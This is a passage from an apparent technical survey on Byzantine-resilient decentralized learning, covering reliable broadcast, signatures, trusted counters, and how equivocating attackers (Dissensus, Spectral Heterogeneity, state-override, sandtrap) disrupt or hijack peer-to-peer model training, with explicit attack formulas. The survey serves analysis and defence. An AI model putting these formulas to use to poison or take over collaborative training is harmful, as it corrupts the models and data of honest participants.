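Neither method needs more agents as the number of parameters grows, because neither guarantees that the whole vector stays in the convex hull of the honest agents' vectors. ByRDiE's condition on the network resembles the source-component condition that Vaidya and colleagues found for single numbers, but ByRDiE requires the source component to have at least f + 1 members.

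The proofs can cover equivocation because, as in W-MSR, any false number that survives trimming lies within the range of the honest numbers. It therefore affects the receiver as a weighted average of two honest numbers would, whatever the adversary sends to other agents.

The assumption about data is harder to satisfy. If only one hospital in a network treats a rare disease, its model may have extreme values for the parameters that help recognize that disease. Its neighbours would then discard those values along with any false ones. The hospital is in the same position as the honest agent with the unusual cost function in Su and Vaidya's proof.

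### Agents that learn by trial and error

In *reinforcement learning*, agents learn from rewards instead of a fixed set of data. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) describes a common version in which several agents act in a shared environment. Each agent can observe the situation and everyone's actions, but sees only its own reward. The agents want to maximize the team's average reward.

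Each agent has a *policy*, which chooses its actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward the team can expect from a given situation. After every action, an agent compares its critic's estimate V(s) for the old situation s with what happened next:

ψ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is its own reward, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the value of future rewards. It adjusts its critic to reduce this error, then averages the critic's parameters with its neighbours'. The averaging is essential because an agent's own rewards would only teach it to serve its own interests. Agents estimate the team's average reward in the same way.

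Because rewards are private, an adversary can train its critic on made-up rewards. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta show in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) that a single adversary can lead all the other agents to adopt policies that serve its own objective. Sundaram and Gharesifard found the same weakness in distributed optimization.

Figura and co-authors apply trimming to this problem in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021). Byzantine agents may send anything, but each honest agent can have at most f of them as neighbours, and the network must be (2f + 1)-robust. The honest agents' critics then agree, and the agents' policies end up near, but not necessarily at, a local optimum for the honest team. Lee and Panagou note that it is generally hard to determine how far the results of such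 methods can be from the attack-free result, and that an adversary may exploit this gap to reduce performance substantially.

Lee and Panagou eliminate this error by assuming a weaker attacker. All agents in their model are honest, but an attacker can alter or block up to F transmissions in each time step. When an agent sends the same message to all its neighbours, they may therefore receive conflicting versions.

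This kind of conflict is easier to resolve because there is a true message to recover. Each agent forwards what it receives, so its neighbours get several copies of each message by different routes. If F = 1 and an agent receives one copy directly and two through different neighbours, at least two of the three are correct. On networks with enough of these routes, the agents' parameters converge to the same limits as without an attack, provided the critics are linear functions of known features. Designers can check this network condition in polynomial time, unlike r-robustness.

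Relaying would not protect against an agent that makes up its rewards. Its neighbours could compare copies and confirm that they had all received the same parameters, but they could not tell whether the rewards behind those parameters were real.

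## Can a sender be forced to tell everyone the same thing?

Agents with private links can often stop an adversary from sending conflicting values, or at least detect it, without changing the network. They can sign their messages, check with one another before accepting anything, or give each agent a small piece of hardware that even its owner can't tamper with. These methods rest on different assumptions, and some work only if messages arrive by known deadlines.

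### Signed messages

A digital signature is a short code attached to a message. Only the signer can produce it, but anyone who knows the signer's public key can check it. So nobody can alter a signed message or invent one in someone else's name. Lamport and colleagues showed that with unforgeable written messages, the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

Three generals can then cope with one traitor. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, he can't show Lieutenant 1 a signed order to retreat, because the commander never signed one. If the commander is the traitor and signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants show each other their orders and both see that he is lying. They follow a rule they agreed on in advance, such as retreating whenever the orders conflict. The ring argument from the impossibility proof no longer works, because the traitor would have to forge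 the signatures of the honest agents it simulates.

The two signed orders also prove the commander's guilt to anyone else, because only the commander could have signed them and an honest commander would have signed only one. But each message must include its round number, or an honest agent that sent 5 in one round and 6 in the next would look guilty.

Forwarding signed orders isn't enough to make the lieutenants agree. Decentralized Thoughts' *Dolev-Strong* (2019) describes a two-round protocol that fails. The commander sends his order in round 1, the lieutenants forward it in round 2, and each obeys if he has seen exactly one order. A treacherous commander can stay silent in round 1 and send a signed "attack" to Lieutenant 1 alone in round 2. Lieutenant 1 attacks, but the protocol ends before he can tell Lieutenant 2, who has seen no order and retreats by default.

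Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, solved this by requiring more signatures in each round. An agent accepts a value in round k only if k different agents have signed it, starting with the sender. It then adds its own signature and forwards the value to everyone in the next round. After f + 1 rounds, an agent that has accepted exactly one value outputs it. Otherwise, it outputs a default that means "the sender is faulty".

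With f = 1, Lieutenant 1 would need two signatures in round 2, so he would ignore the late order. For any f, there are two cases:

- If an honest agent accepts a value before the last round, it still has time to forward it to everyone.
- If it accepts a value in the last round, f + 1 agents have signed that value. At least one of them is honest and has already forwarded it to everyone.

Either way, the other honest agents get the value in time. No agent needs to forward more than two values, because two conflicting values are enough to prove that the sender is dishonest.

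With ten agents and three traitors, this takes four rounds and at most 180 messages. In earlier methods, the number of messages grew exponentially with f. Dolev and Strong also gave a method without signatures, which would take 16 rounds here. They proved that no method can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds, even with signatures and even if faulty agents only fail to pass messages on.

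The protocol depends heavily on deadlines, since agents must reject a value that arrives with too few signatures for that round. An agent that was offline can't check when a value arrived, so it has to ask the others, and it can't rely on their answers if most of them are traitors. According to Decentralized Thoughts, the protocol therefore fails for passive or offline clients once half of the agents are faulty. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, 2025) traces a long-standing puzzle to such details: Dolev and Strong's approach can tolerate 99% adversaries, yet other researchers proved that tolerating more than 50% is impossible in what looks like the same setting.

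### Bracha's reliable broadcast

Agents without signatures or deadlines can use *reliable broadcast*. If the sender is honest, all honest agents eventually deliver its message, meaning they accept it as final. If the sender is Byzantine, either all honest agents eventually deliver the same message or none of them deliver anything.

Gabriel Bracha's protocol from the 1980s does this with at least 3f + 1 fully connected agents. Clement, Junqueira and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, set out its steps:

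1. Send: the sender sends its message to everyone.
2. Echo: each agent repeats to everyone the first message it gets from the sender, and ignores any later ones.
3. Ready: an agent tells everyone it is ready to deliver a message once it has (n + f + 1)/2 echoes of it, rounded up. It also does so once it has f + 1 ready messages for it, even if it has too few echoes.
4. Deliver: an agent delivers the message once it has n − f ready messages for it.

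Agents count their own echoes and ready messages too. With n = 4 and f = 1, an agent needs three echoes or two ready messages to become ready, and three ready messages to deliver.

Suppose the sender S is Byzantine and the other three agents, P, Q and R, are honest. S sends a to P and Q, and b to R.

R is the only honest agent that echoes b. Even if S echoes b too, there are only two echoes, and three are required. S can also send a ready message for b, but one is too few to make any other agent ready. No honest agent ever becomes ready for b, so none delivers it.

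P and Q both echo a, so S can decide whether a gets a third echo. It can even send that echo to some agents and not others:

| What S does next | What happens |
|---|---|
| Echoes a to nobody | Nobody becomes ready, and nobody delivers |
| Echoes a to P, then stays silent | Only P becomes ready, and nobody delivers |
| Echoes a to P, then sends Q a ready message for a | Q has two ready messages and joins P; R then has two and joins as well; all three deliver a |
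| Echoes a to P and Q | P and Q become ready; R joins them; all three deliver a |

In the last two cases, R delivers a although S sent it b. S can choose between a and nothing, but it can't make two honest agents deliver different messages.

For any n and f, at most one message can reach the echo threshold. If two different messages both reached it, at least f + 1 agents would have echoed both. At least one of those agents would be honest, which is impossible because honest agents echo only once.

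The ready step ensures that if one honest agent delivers a message, all of them eventually do. An agent that delivers has n − f ready messages, and at least f + 1 of them came from honest agents, which sent them to everyone. Every other honest agent therefore becomes ready too, and eventually they all have enough ready messages to deliver. If agents delivered as soon as they had three echoes, S could echo a to P alone, and P would be the only one to deliver. *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast in Sparse Networks* (Duan, Nicely and Zhang, 2016) calls this weaker guarantee *consistent broadcast*. No two honest agents deliver different messages, but some may deliver while others don't.

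With only three agents, the echo threshold would still be three, so a single silent traitor could stop an honest sender's message from ever getting through. Reliable broadcast therefore stops a traitor from equivocating only on networks that already have at least 3f + 1 agents. Bracha and Toueg, in *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols*, found the same threshold for asynchronous consensus protocols that finish with probability 1. More than two thirds of the agents must be honest, compared with more than half if faulty agents can only stop.

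Without deadlines, agents can't tell a faulty sender from a slow one, so when all n agents broadcast at once, each can count on delivering only n − f messages. Mizrahi Erbes and Wattenhofer discovered in *Quit-Resistant Reliable Broadcast and Efficient Terminating Gather* that an agent that quits at that point can leave others stuck, because it stops helping with broadcasts that it hasn't delivered but they may still need. Their modified version of Bracha's protocol lets agents quit safely.

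When some pairs of agents have no direct link, those agents also need a way to get messages to each other past traitors. According to Bonomi, Decouchant and colleagues (2021), the state-of-the-art solution combines Bracha's protocol with an algorithm by Dolev that lets such agents communicate reliably.

### Trusted counters and logs

Hardware can prevent a sender from equivocating. Suppose each agent has a chip that holds a secret key and a counter. The chip signs every outgoing message together with a number that it never uses again. If C tries to tell A "0" and B "1", the chip gives the two messages different numbers, say, 7 and 8. If B last received message 6, it knows that message 7 is missing and won't accept message 8 without it. C can keep B waiting, but it can't give A and B different versions of message 7.

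TrInc, a design by Levin and co-authors, uses a trusted counter that never decreases and a key for certifying messages. An earlier design by Chun and co-authors, attested append-only memory (A2M), uses a trusted log instead. An agent can add entries to its log but can't rewrite old ones. Chun and co-authors used A2M to build a replicated service that needs only 2f + 1 copies of a server instead of 3f + 1. Clement and colleagues credit them with coining the term "equivocation".

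This approach assumes that an attacker who controls the rest of an agent's machine still can't control the chip. *uBFT* (2022) describes it as a hybrid model, in which most of the system may be Byzantine but the trusted part can fail only by crashing. The trusted part should be as small and simple as possible, so that it is less likely to contain exploitable bugs.

### Why asynchronous agents need both

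Clement and colleagues proved that, in an asynchronous system, preventing equivocation doesn't by itself reduce the number of agents needed, so it can't alone explain the saving from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1.

A system with f = 1 has a sender S and two other agents, P and Q. S and P cannot tell whether Q has crashed, so they must be able to deliver the message without it. S might then crash before any of its messages reach Q. All honest agents must deliver if one does, so Q must be able to deliver the message using only what P sends it.

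P can abuse this if it is the traitor. S honestly sends m, but its messages to Q are slow. P sends Q the messages it would have sent if S had sent m′. Q delivers m′ while S delivers m, so the protocol fails. P hasn't equivocated, because it can make the same false report to everyone. A trusted counter would certify P's messages as usual, since P is lying only about what it received.

P couldn't do this if S signed its messages, because it would need S's signature on m′. But Q must be able to check the signature itself, which not every kind of authentication allows. Many systems use message authentication codes (MACs), which take much less computation than signatures but rely on a secret key. P can check a code that S made for it, but Q may not be able to. Clement and colleagues call authentication *transferable* if an agent can forward a message and the next agent can check it equally well.

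Signatures aren't enough by themselves either. Suppose now that S is the traitor and signs m for P and m′ for Q, while the link between P and Q is slow. P can't wait for Q, because Q may have crashed, so P delivers m. Q delivers m′ for the same reason. When they compare messages, the two signatures prove S's guilt, but P and Q have already delivered different messages. With Dolev and Strong's deadlines, they would have compared messages before deciding.

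The table gives the minimum number of agents on a fully connected network:

| What the agents have | Exact consensus, synchronous | Reliable broadcast, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Transferable signatures | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Protection against equivocation | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Both | 2f + 1 | 2f + 1 |

With deadlines, either one is enough to save f agents. Without deadlines, agents need both. (The synchronous figures stay at 2f + 1 even with signatures because consensus starts from each agent's own input, and a traitor can sign a false one.)

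To prove that both together are enough, Clement and colleagues give a general method for converting a protocol that tolerates f crashes into one that tolerates f Byzantine agents. Each agent attaches to every message its entire history of signed messages, sent and received. The recipient runs its own copy of the sender's program on that history to check that it produces the same message, then checks the earlier messages in the same way. A Byzantine agent can't forge its history or show different versions of it to different agents, so it can only send what an honest agent with that history would have sent, or stop sending, as a crashed agent would.

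The converted protocol needs no extra agents or messages, but the messages become enormous. Clement and colleagues describe the method as a proof of possibility, not a practical design, and suggest reusing earlier checks to save work. Ben-David, Chan and Shi (2022) returned to the subject ten years later in *Revisiting the Power of Non-Equivocation in Distributed Protocols*. *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (2019) applies the same conversion but prevents equivocation with a reliable broadcast protocol instead of a trusted counter. *Recipe* (2025) reports that modern cloud hardware can reach the 2f + 1 minimum with high performance.

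*Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021) limits this saving to *weak* asynchronous agreement, which usually requires the output to match the inputs only if all agents are honest and start with the same value. *Strong* agreement requires a match whenever the honest agents start with the same value, even if other agents are faulty. Without deadlines, strong agreement takes more than 3f agents even if faulty agents can only crash. An agent can wait for only n − f inputs, and f of those may come from faulty agents, so the honest inputs are guaranteed to outnumber the faulty ones only if n is more than 3f.

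### Catching the sender afterwards

Agents can also use messages as soon as they arrive and check for conflicts later by comparing *hashes*, without exchanging the messages again. A hash is a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, that a standard function computes from a message of any size. Identical messages have identical hashes, and finding two different messages with the same hash is practically impossible.

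Suppose S sends a to P and Q but b to R, and the three recipients then compare hashes. P and Q report the hash of a, and R reports the hash of b. They know that somebody is lying, but it could be R rather than S. If S had to sign the hash and round number of each message, R could show S's signature on the hash of b to prove to P and Q that S lied. The proof takes a few hundred bytes, however large the messages are.

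Duan and colleagues use votes to settle such cases in sparse networks. Their agents use MACs until something goes wrong, then switch to signatures. The agents assume that there is at most one traitor in each local zone. An agent raises an alert if copies of a message that arrive by separate routes don't match. Other agents accuse the sender on either of two grounds:

- Three agents in the zone report three different messages. At least two of the reports are honest, so the sender must have sent at least two versions.
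- Two agents report one message and two report another. At most one of the four is lying, so two honest agents must have received different messages.

A single dissenter, like R in the example, isn't enough to prove that the sender lied, because the dissenter may be lying. Duan and colleagues' protocol tolerates a single dissenter, since the agents can still deliver the message that the others received.

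A sender can also do harm by sending its message to some agents and nothing to the rest, which leaves no contradictory messages to compare. Duan and colleagues treat a missing message as an empty one, which conflicts with the real one, but this works only with deadlines. *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks* proves that, in general, agents can permanently convict another agent only for something it did, not for something it failed to do, since otherwise they might convict an honest agent whose messages were slow. Among punishable faults, equivocation is easier to detect without deadlines than sending a message that couldn't have followed from the messages the sender received.

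By the time the agents detect a conflict by comparing hashes, they may already have averaged the conflicting models into their own. They can exclude the sender from later rounds, but to undo the damage they would need copies of their own models saved before the attack. Detection also requires that the agents that received different versions can reach each other through honest agents. Khan and colleagues point out that on a shared radio channel, neighbours can avoid both problems by overhearing the conflict as it happens.

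Comparing hashes also requires exact copies, because changing a single bit gives a completely different hash. Over the noisy radio links that Sinha and colleagues studied, every comparison would look like a conflict.

### The cost of broadcasting a large model

Bracha's protocol sends little data when messages are short, but agents that train a model together may have to broadcast all its parameters. A model with one billion parameters takes up 4 GB at four bytes per parameter. In a group of ten agents with no protection against conflicting messages, an agent sends nine copies, or 36 GB.

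In a naive version of reliable broadcast, every message contains the full model. The sender sends nine copies, then each of the ten agents sends nine copies as echoes and nine more in its ready messages. Delivering one agent's model therefore takes 189 copies, or 756 GB. If all ten agents broadcast in every round, the total is 7.56 TB per round. On connections of 10 gigabits per second, each agent would spend about ten minutes per round uploading.

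Agents can avoid most of this traffic by putting only the model's hash in the echo and ready messages. The sender still sends the full model to everyone, but the 180 echo and ready messages add less than 6 kB in total, so overall traffic is again about 36 GB.

A Byzantine sender might withhold the model from some agents, or send them a different one. Honest agents therefore echo a hash only after they have received the full model, so that others can get it from them. With f = 3, an agent needs seven echoes before it becomes ready. At most three of those are from traitors, so at least four honest agents have the model. The remaining honest agents, at most three, can download it from them and check it against the hash. These downloads add up to 12 GB if each succeeds on the first try, and more if agents first ask traitors who send false data or don't answer.

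*Erasure coding* avoids these requests. The sender turns the model into ten fragments of 1 GB each, any four of which are enough to rebuild it. It sends each agent one fragment and the hashes of all ten. Each agent then echoes its fragment to the others, so everyone can collect enough to rebuild the model. The code can't require more than four fragments, because the three traitors among the seven echoing agents might withhold theirs.

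A Byzantine sender could send fragments that don't all come from one model, so that different sets of four fragments produce different results. To prevent this, each agent re-encodes the model it rebuilt and checks all ten resulting fragments against the list of hashes. Honest agents have the same list, so they all accept the model or all reject it.

| Method | One agent's model | All ten models | Upload time per agent |
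|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36 GB | 360 GB | 29 seconds |
| Full model in every message | 756 GB | 7.56 TB | 10 minutes |
| Hashes in ready messages only | 396 GB | 3.96 TB | 5 minutes |
| Hashes in echoes and ready messages | 36 GB or more | 360 GB or more | 29 seconds or more |
| Erasure coding | 99 GB | 990 GB | 79 seconds |

Hashes save the most bandwidth if the sender is honest. Erasure coding uses more in that case, but agents don't have to find someone who will send them a missing model.

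*Extending Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement with Crusader Agreement* (2025) gives a protocol for agreeing on long messages whose traffic is proportional to the message length times the number of agents, plus terms that don't depend on the length. That product is 40 GB in this example, but the constant of proportionality grows as the share of traitors approaches one third, so the actual traffic could be several times higher with three traitors among ten agents.

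If the agents only want to detect equivocation afterwards, they need to send very little extra data. Each agent sends the other nine a list of ten hashes, which adds less than 30 kB per round to the 360 GB of models.

### The same lie to everyone

With any of these methods, an agent can still send everyone the same harmful value. The agent's signature is valid, its counter certifies the message, and everyone's hashes match, so the value passes every check. Under plain averaging, for example, a broadcast adversary can pull all the honest agents to a value of its choice.

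Even Clement and colleagues' method of replaying an agent's history wouldn't catch an agent that trains correctly on made-up data. The recipient can check that a message follows from the sender's program and the messages the sender received, but it has to trust inputs from outside the system.

*Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines training over reliable broadcast with a score for each update, based on its distance from the others and its stability between rounds. Low-scoring updates get less weight.

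## What can conflicting messages do to decentralized learning?

Suppose honest agents A, B and C hold the values 0, 1 and 2. They have links to one another and to an attacker, and in each round every honest agent averages its own value equally with the three it receives. The attacker sends −3 to A, 1 to B and 5 to C:

- A moves to (0 + 1 + 2 − 3)/4 = 0.
- B moves to (0 + 1 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.
- C moves to (0 + 1 + 2 + 5)/4 = 2.

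Nobody has moved, so the attacker can repeat the same three messages and freeze the agents for ever.

If the attacker had to send the same number z to everyone, all three agents would move to (3 + z)/4 and agree after one round. Their shared value would differ from the honest average by (z − 1)/4, so the attacker could bias it by any amount but couldn't prevent them from agreeing. The frozen agents, by contrast, still average exactly 1, but only B holds that value.

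In decentralized learning, an attacker that cancels the averaging in this way leaves every agent training only on its own data.

### Cancelling the neighbours' influence

Peng and Ling proposed an early attack of this kind, the *zero-sum attack*, in 2020. As He and colleagues describe it, the attackers around an agent add up the values of its honest neighbours, and each sends the agent an equal share of the negative of that sum, so that everything the agent receives adds up to zero. In the example, the attacker would send −3 to A, −2 to B and −1 to C.

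The agents learn nothing from one another, but each still divides its own value by four, so they move to 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and eventually converge to 0. The false values can also be easy to spot. If the agents held 10, 11 and 12, the attacker would have to send −23, −22 and −21. The experiments by He and colleagues did not include this attack.

Their own *Dissensus* attack keeps the false values closer to the recipient's. Each attacker next to agent i sends it

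xᵢ − εᵢ · [Σₖ Wᵢₖ(xₖ − xᵢ)] / [Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ],

where k runs over i's honest neighbours, j runs over the attackers next to i, and εᵢ sets the strength of the attack. The sum over k is the distance that the honest neighbours would pull agent i. With εᵢ = 1, the attackers pull it equally far the other way, so it stays where it is. This formula gives the messages −3, 1 and 5 in the first example. For agents holding 10, 11 and 12, it gives 7, 11 and 15, which are much harder to spot than the zero-sum messages.

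A smaller ε only slows agreement, but it makes the messages look less suspicious. With ε above 1, the agents move apart. At 1.5, a value He and colleagues used in several experiments, the gap between A and C would grow by 37.5% per round, from 2 to about 48 after ten rounds.

He and colleagues also claim that on a fully connected network, plain averaging recovers the correct consensus despite the attack, but their proof is about the average over all honest agents. In the example, where the network is fully connected, the attacker pushes A away from C exactly as hard as it pushes C away from A. The pushes cancel and the average stays at 1, but the individual agents remain frozen and never agree. The pushes also cancel on sparser networks, as long as each pair of honest neighbours uses the same weight for each other and ε is the same for everyone, so full connection offers no special protection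 here.

In *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023) tested the Dissensus attack on plain averaging with eight honest agents and one attacker. They started with a ring and added links between the honest agents until all eight were neighbours. The honest models differed most on the ring and least on the densest network. But the attacker kept the same number of neighbours throughout, so on the densest network it could send false models to only some of the honest agents. The test doesn't show what happens when the attacker can reach every honest agent, as in the example.

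### Pushing two halves of a network apart

The Dissensus attack is designed to maximize disagreement after the next round. Gaucher and colleagues call this short-sighted, because honest agents quickly average away some kinds of disagreement. Their *Spectral Heterogeneity* attack targets the kind that lasts longest.

Suppose six honest agents form two triangles joined by a single link. The agents in the left triangle all hold 0, and those in the right all hold 1. Four of the six agree with all their honest neighbours, so Dissensus sends them their own values and pushes only the two agents at the ends of the link. Spectral Heterogeneity pushes all six, the left triangle downwards and the right triangle upwards.

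The attacker works out these pushes from the *Laplacian* of the honest network, a matrix with each agent's total link weight on its diagonal and the negative of each link's weight elsewhere. Each eigenvector is a pattern of disagreement that keeps its shape while the honest agents average. A pattern with eigenvalue μ shrinks to 1 − ημ times its size each round, where η is the size of the averaging step, so patterns with small eigenvalues last longest.

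The eigenvector with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is called the *Fiedler vector*. The signs of its entries typically divide the network at its weakest point. In the two triangles, a disagreement that follows this pattern shrinks by only about 10% per round, even at the largest step size that Gaucher and colleagues' theory allows. If two agents in the same triangle disagree only with each other, the gap shrinks by about 66% per round.

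If e is the Fiedler vector, scaled to length 1, the attacker sends agent i the value xᵢ + ζᵢaᵢ, where

aᵢ = eᵢ · Σₖ eₖxₖ

and k runs over all the honest agents. The sum measures how much of the current disagreement already follows the Fiedler pattern, and eᵢ determines agent i's share of the push. In the triangles, the agents away from the link get pushes about 1.8 times as large as those at its ends. The attacker chooses the scale ζᵢ separately for each recipient, by searching for the value that causes the largest error after the recipient has applied its defence.

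Gaucher and colleagues tested the attack on 26 honest agents learning to recognize handwritten digits. The agents formed two fully connected groups of 13, and each had eight links to the other group. After 300 rounds, Spectral Heterogeneity disrupted three of four defended methods more than Dissensus did, while the fourth still performed well. Each learning experiment used only one random seed. On a second task, classifying small colour photographs, Dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity sometimes raised the training loss without lowering accuracy on new images.

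The attackers' location matters too. He et al. point out that attackers who can choose which agents to target could concentrate on the few links that keep a network connected. According to *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), researchers usually treat location as a minor experimental detail. On a fully connected network, location makes essentially no difference because every position is the same.

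### Taking over an agent

As with single numbers, an attacker that knows everything else in an agent's average can set that agent's next model exactly. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) calls this the *state-override* attack. It works no matter how many neighbours the victim has.

This doesn't always require conflicting messages. To move A, B and C to 7 in the first example, the attacker would send 25 to all three, since (0 + 1 + 2 + 25)/4 = 7. But if A and C had no link, the agents would average different sets of values, and the attacker would have to send 20 to A, 25 to B and 18 to C. A broadcast adversary could still bring them all gradually to 7 by sending 7 in every round. On a fully connected network, it could not give each agent a different model of its choice.

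Pasquini and colleagues used the attack to steal data. In the first round, the attacker replaces the victim's model with one designed so that its gradients reveal the victim's training images. In the second, the attacker receives the victim's update, extracts the gradient and reconstructs the images. Pasquini and colleagues show examples recovered from a batch of 64.

Raynal and colleagues used it to ruin training instead. Eight honest agents were learning to recognize digits, and the attacker tried to replace their models with one whose parameters were all zero. The honest agents used He and colleagues' clipping rule, which limits how far each neighbour can move an agent in one round, so the takeover was slower than under plain averaging. The attacker overwrote its neighbours' models first, and they passed the damage on. Within 150 of the 300 training epochs, every honest agent held the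 attacker's model.

These results don't show how much the conflicting messages contributed. The attacker wanted all the agents to hold the same model, and Raynal and colleagues did not test how close the attacker would have come to this goal by sending them all the same message.

### Isolating one victim

The *sandtrap* attack, also from Raynal and colleagues, isolates one agent while leaving its links intact. To isolate C in the first example, the attacker could send 5 to C and −1 to both A and B. C would stay at 2, while A and B would move to 0.5, the average of their own two values. Repeating the messages would keep all three agents at these values, and neither side would influence the other.

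An attacker linked to all three agents can't isolate one of them by broadcasting, because A, B and C would then agree. It could isolate an agent without equivocating only in special cases, for example if that agent were the attacker's only neighbour.

In Raynal and colleagues' version, the adversary sends the victim a message that cancels its neighbours' contributions, and sends the other agents an average of the honest models that excludes the victim's. This second message doesn't cancel what the victim sends, so the victim's neighbours keep averaging in a model trained only on the victim's data.

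This table gives the honest agents' accuracy after 300 epochs, again with clipping at a fixed limit. In the torus, each agent has four neighbours. In the dumbbell, the victim is the bridge between two groups.

| Attack | Torus | Dumbbell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 80.8% |
| State-override, all honest agents | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Sandtrap, victim | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Sandtrap, other honest agents | 49.4% | 35.3% |

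The attack is supposed to let the other agents train normally, but they also lost a lot of accuracy, partly because each agent had examples of only some digits, so isolating the victim deprived the others of its data. Raynal and colleagues suggest comparing the result with training that leaves the victim out, but they give no figure for that comparison. In the dumbbell, isolating the victim also stopped the two groups from learning from each other.

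### What does the attacker need to know?

The attacks differ greatly in how much information they require. Pasquini and colleagues' *echo attack* requires the least, because the attacker just sends each neighbour's own model back to it. In the first example, this would move the agents to 0.75, 1 and 1.25, so it slows agreement without preventing it. When agents are training, it makes them fit their own data too closely. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data grew fourfold.

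| Attack | What the attacker must know to choose its message to agent i |
|---|---|
| Echo | Agent i's model |
| Zero-sum | The models of i's honest neighbours |
| Dissensus | Agent i's model, its honest neighbours' models and the averaging weights |
| State-override | The same as for Dissensus |
| Sandtrap | The same as for Dissensus if i is the victim; otherwise the honest models other than the victim's |
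| Spectral Heterogeneity | All the honest models and every link between honest agents |

In their exact form, all these attacks use the models that honest agents send in the current round, so the attacker has to send last. Pasquini et al. call such an attacker "rushing". They report that state-override works about as well with models from the previous round if a fixed schedule prevents the attacker from sending last. He et al. and Gaucher et al. avoid the issue by assuming that the attackers already know everything.

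Most of these attacks require the attacker to know only one neighbourhood. Many decentralized learning systems let agents choose their neighbours, so an attacker can link to a victim and all of the victim's neighbours.

The attacker doesn't need to know in advance who the victim's neighbours are. After averaging models, the victim takes only a small gradient step, so the model it sends next is close to that average. If the attacker is linked to all the victim's neighbours, it can try averaging different sets of the models it received in the previous round. The set whose average is closest to the victim's new model reveals the neighbours.

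Agents can hide their individual models with *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic technique that lets each agent see only the combined result. This would stop state-override, which depends on knowing the separate contributions. But Pasquini and colleagues describe how an attacker that controls two agents can get around secure aggregation. One agent links to the victim and some other agents, and the second links to the same agents except the victim. Subtracting the second agent's combined result from the first's gives the victim's model.

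### Attacks designed for a central server

Researchers also test decentralized systems with two attacks from 2019, "A Little Is Enough" and "Fall of Empires". Both were designed for training with a central server, where each attacker sends one update to one recipient and so cannot send conflicting values. They try to bias training with updates that look harmless enough to get past a defence.

In *A Little Is Enough*, the attackers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter and send μ − zσ. They keep z small so that some honest values are further from the mean than theirs. With ten agents, three of them attackers, the formula from He and colleagues sets z to about 0.18. About three of the seven honest agents should then be further from the mean on the same side. Together with the three attackers, they make up six of the ten agents, a majority.

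In *Fall of Empires*, every attacker sends −ε times the average honest gradient. With seven honest agents, three attackers and ε = 0.5, a plain average would point in the same direction as the honest average but be only 55% as long, so training would slow down. The attackers would need an ε above 7/3 to reverse the direction, which a defence could detect more easily.

These attacks need some changes on a peer-to-peer network, where agents usually exchange models instead of gradients and no single average applies to everyone. He and colleagues adapt A Little Is Enough by calculating μ and σ separately over each recipient's neighbours. The attacker therefore sends different messages to different agents on a sparse network, but nearly identical ones on a fully connected network, where the neighbourhoods are almost the same.

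Gaucher and colleagues instead start from the recipient's model and add a multiple of a chosen direction. For A Little Is Enough, the direction is the standard deviation across all honest models, and for Fall of Empires it is the negative of their average. The direction is the same for every recipient, but the starting point and the multiple vary.

They changed earlier experimental code by Farhadkhani and colleagues, in which the attackers started from the average of all honest models and sent every agent the same false model. On a sparse network, that average may be far from the models of a particular agent's neighbours. A defence that trims outliers would then discard the false model, and the experiment would make the defence look stronger than it is.

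Because of these adaptations, attackers in Gaucher and colleagues' experiments equivocate under both Dissensus and A Little Is Enough. The two attacks differ only in how the attackers choose the false models, so comparing them does not compare an equivocator with a broadcast adversary.

### Comparing the same attacker with and without equivocation

Raynal and colleagues come closest to testing what equivocation adds. They used eight honest agents, one attacker and plain averaging, and ran a simple "noisy attack" in two settings:

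- On a fully connected peer-to-peer network, the attacker sent each agent a slightly noisy copy of that agent's own model.
- With a central server, it sent the server a slightly noisy copy of the average honest model.

Without an attacker, the two systems would do the same thing, since every agent would end each round with the average of all the models. Under attack, the peer-to-peer agents were less accurate than the server's model. Raynal and colleagues attribute the entire difference to the attacker's ability to send different updates to different agents. When they repeated the test with two robust aggregation rules, the attack had no real effect on the fully connected network.

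The comparison supports their conclusion, but it doesn't measure the advantage well. The noise was tiny in both settings, at most 0.0005 per parameter before averaging, and the main difference was the model it was added to. The server's attacker sent a noisy copy of the average honest model, which barely affects the average, so it was almost harmless. Sending each agent a noisy copy of its own model doubles that agent's weight on itself and slows agreement, much like the echo attack. A broadcast adversary could have done far more damage with a different message, since under plain averaging it could have moved every agent to a useless model in one round.

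Pasquini and colleagues similarly compare the echo attack in peer-to-peer and server-based learning, but they measured it only in the peer-to-peer setting. They expect an attacker that can only echo the global model to a server to have little or no effect.

A fair test would compare the most damaging single message with the most damaging set of conflicting messages, using the same network, data and aggregation rule. The rule would also have to be robust, since under plain averaging either attacker can destroy the models completely. None of these experiments does this. The formulas prove that equivocation can keep fully connected agents from agreeing when a broadcast adversary can't, but any estimate of how much accuracy a defended system would lose is still an inference.

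## How many attackers can learning from neighbours alone withstand?

Agents can catch conflicting messages by comparing what each of them received, but this requires extra traffic and routes that avoid the attackers. In many defences, each agent instead uses only the models its neighbours send in the current round, and limits how much they can change its own model. Attackers can then send different models to different neighbours undetected, so these defences have to work even when that happens.

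### Counting links instead of attackers

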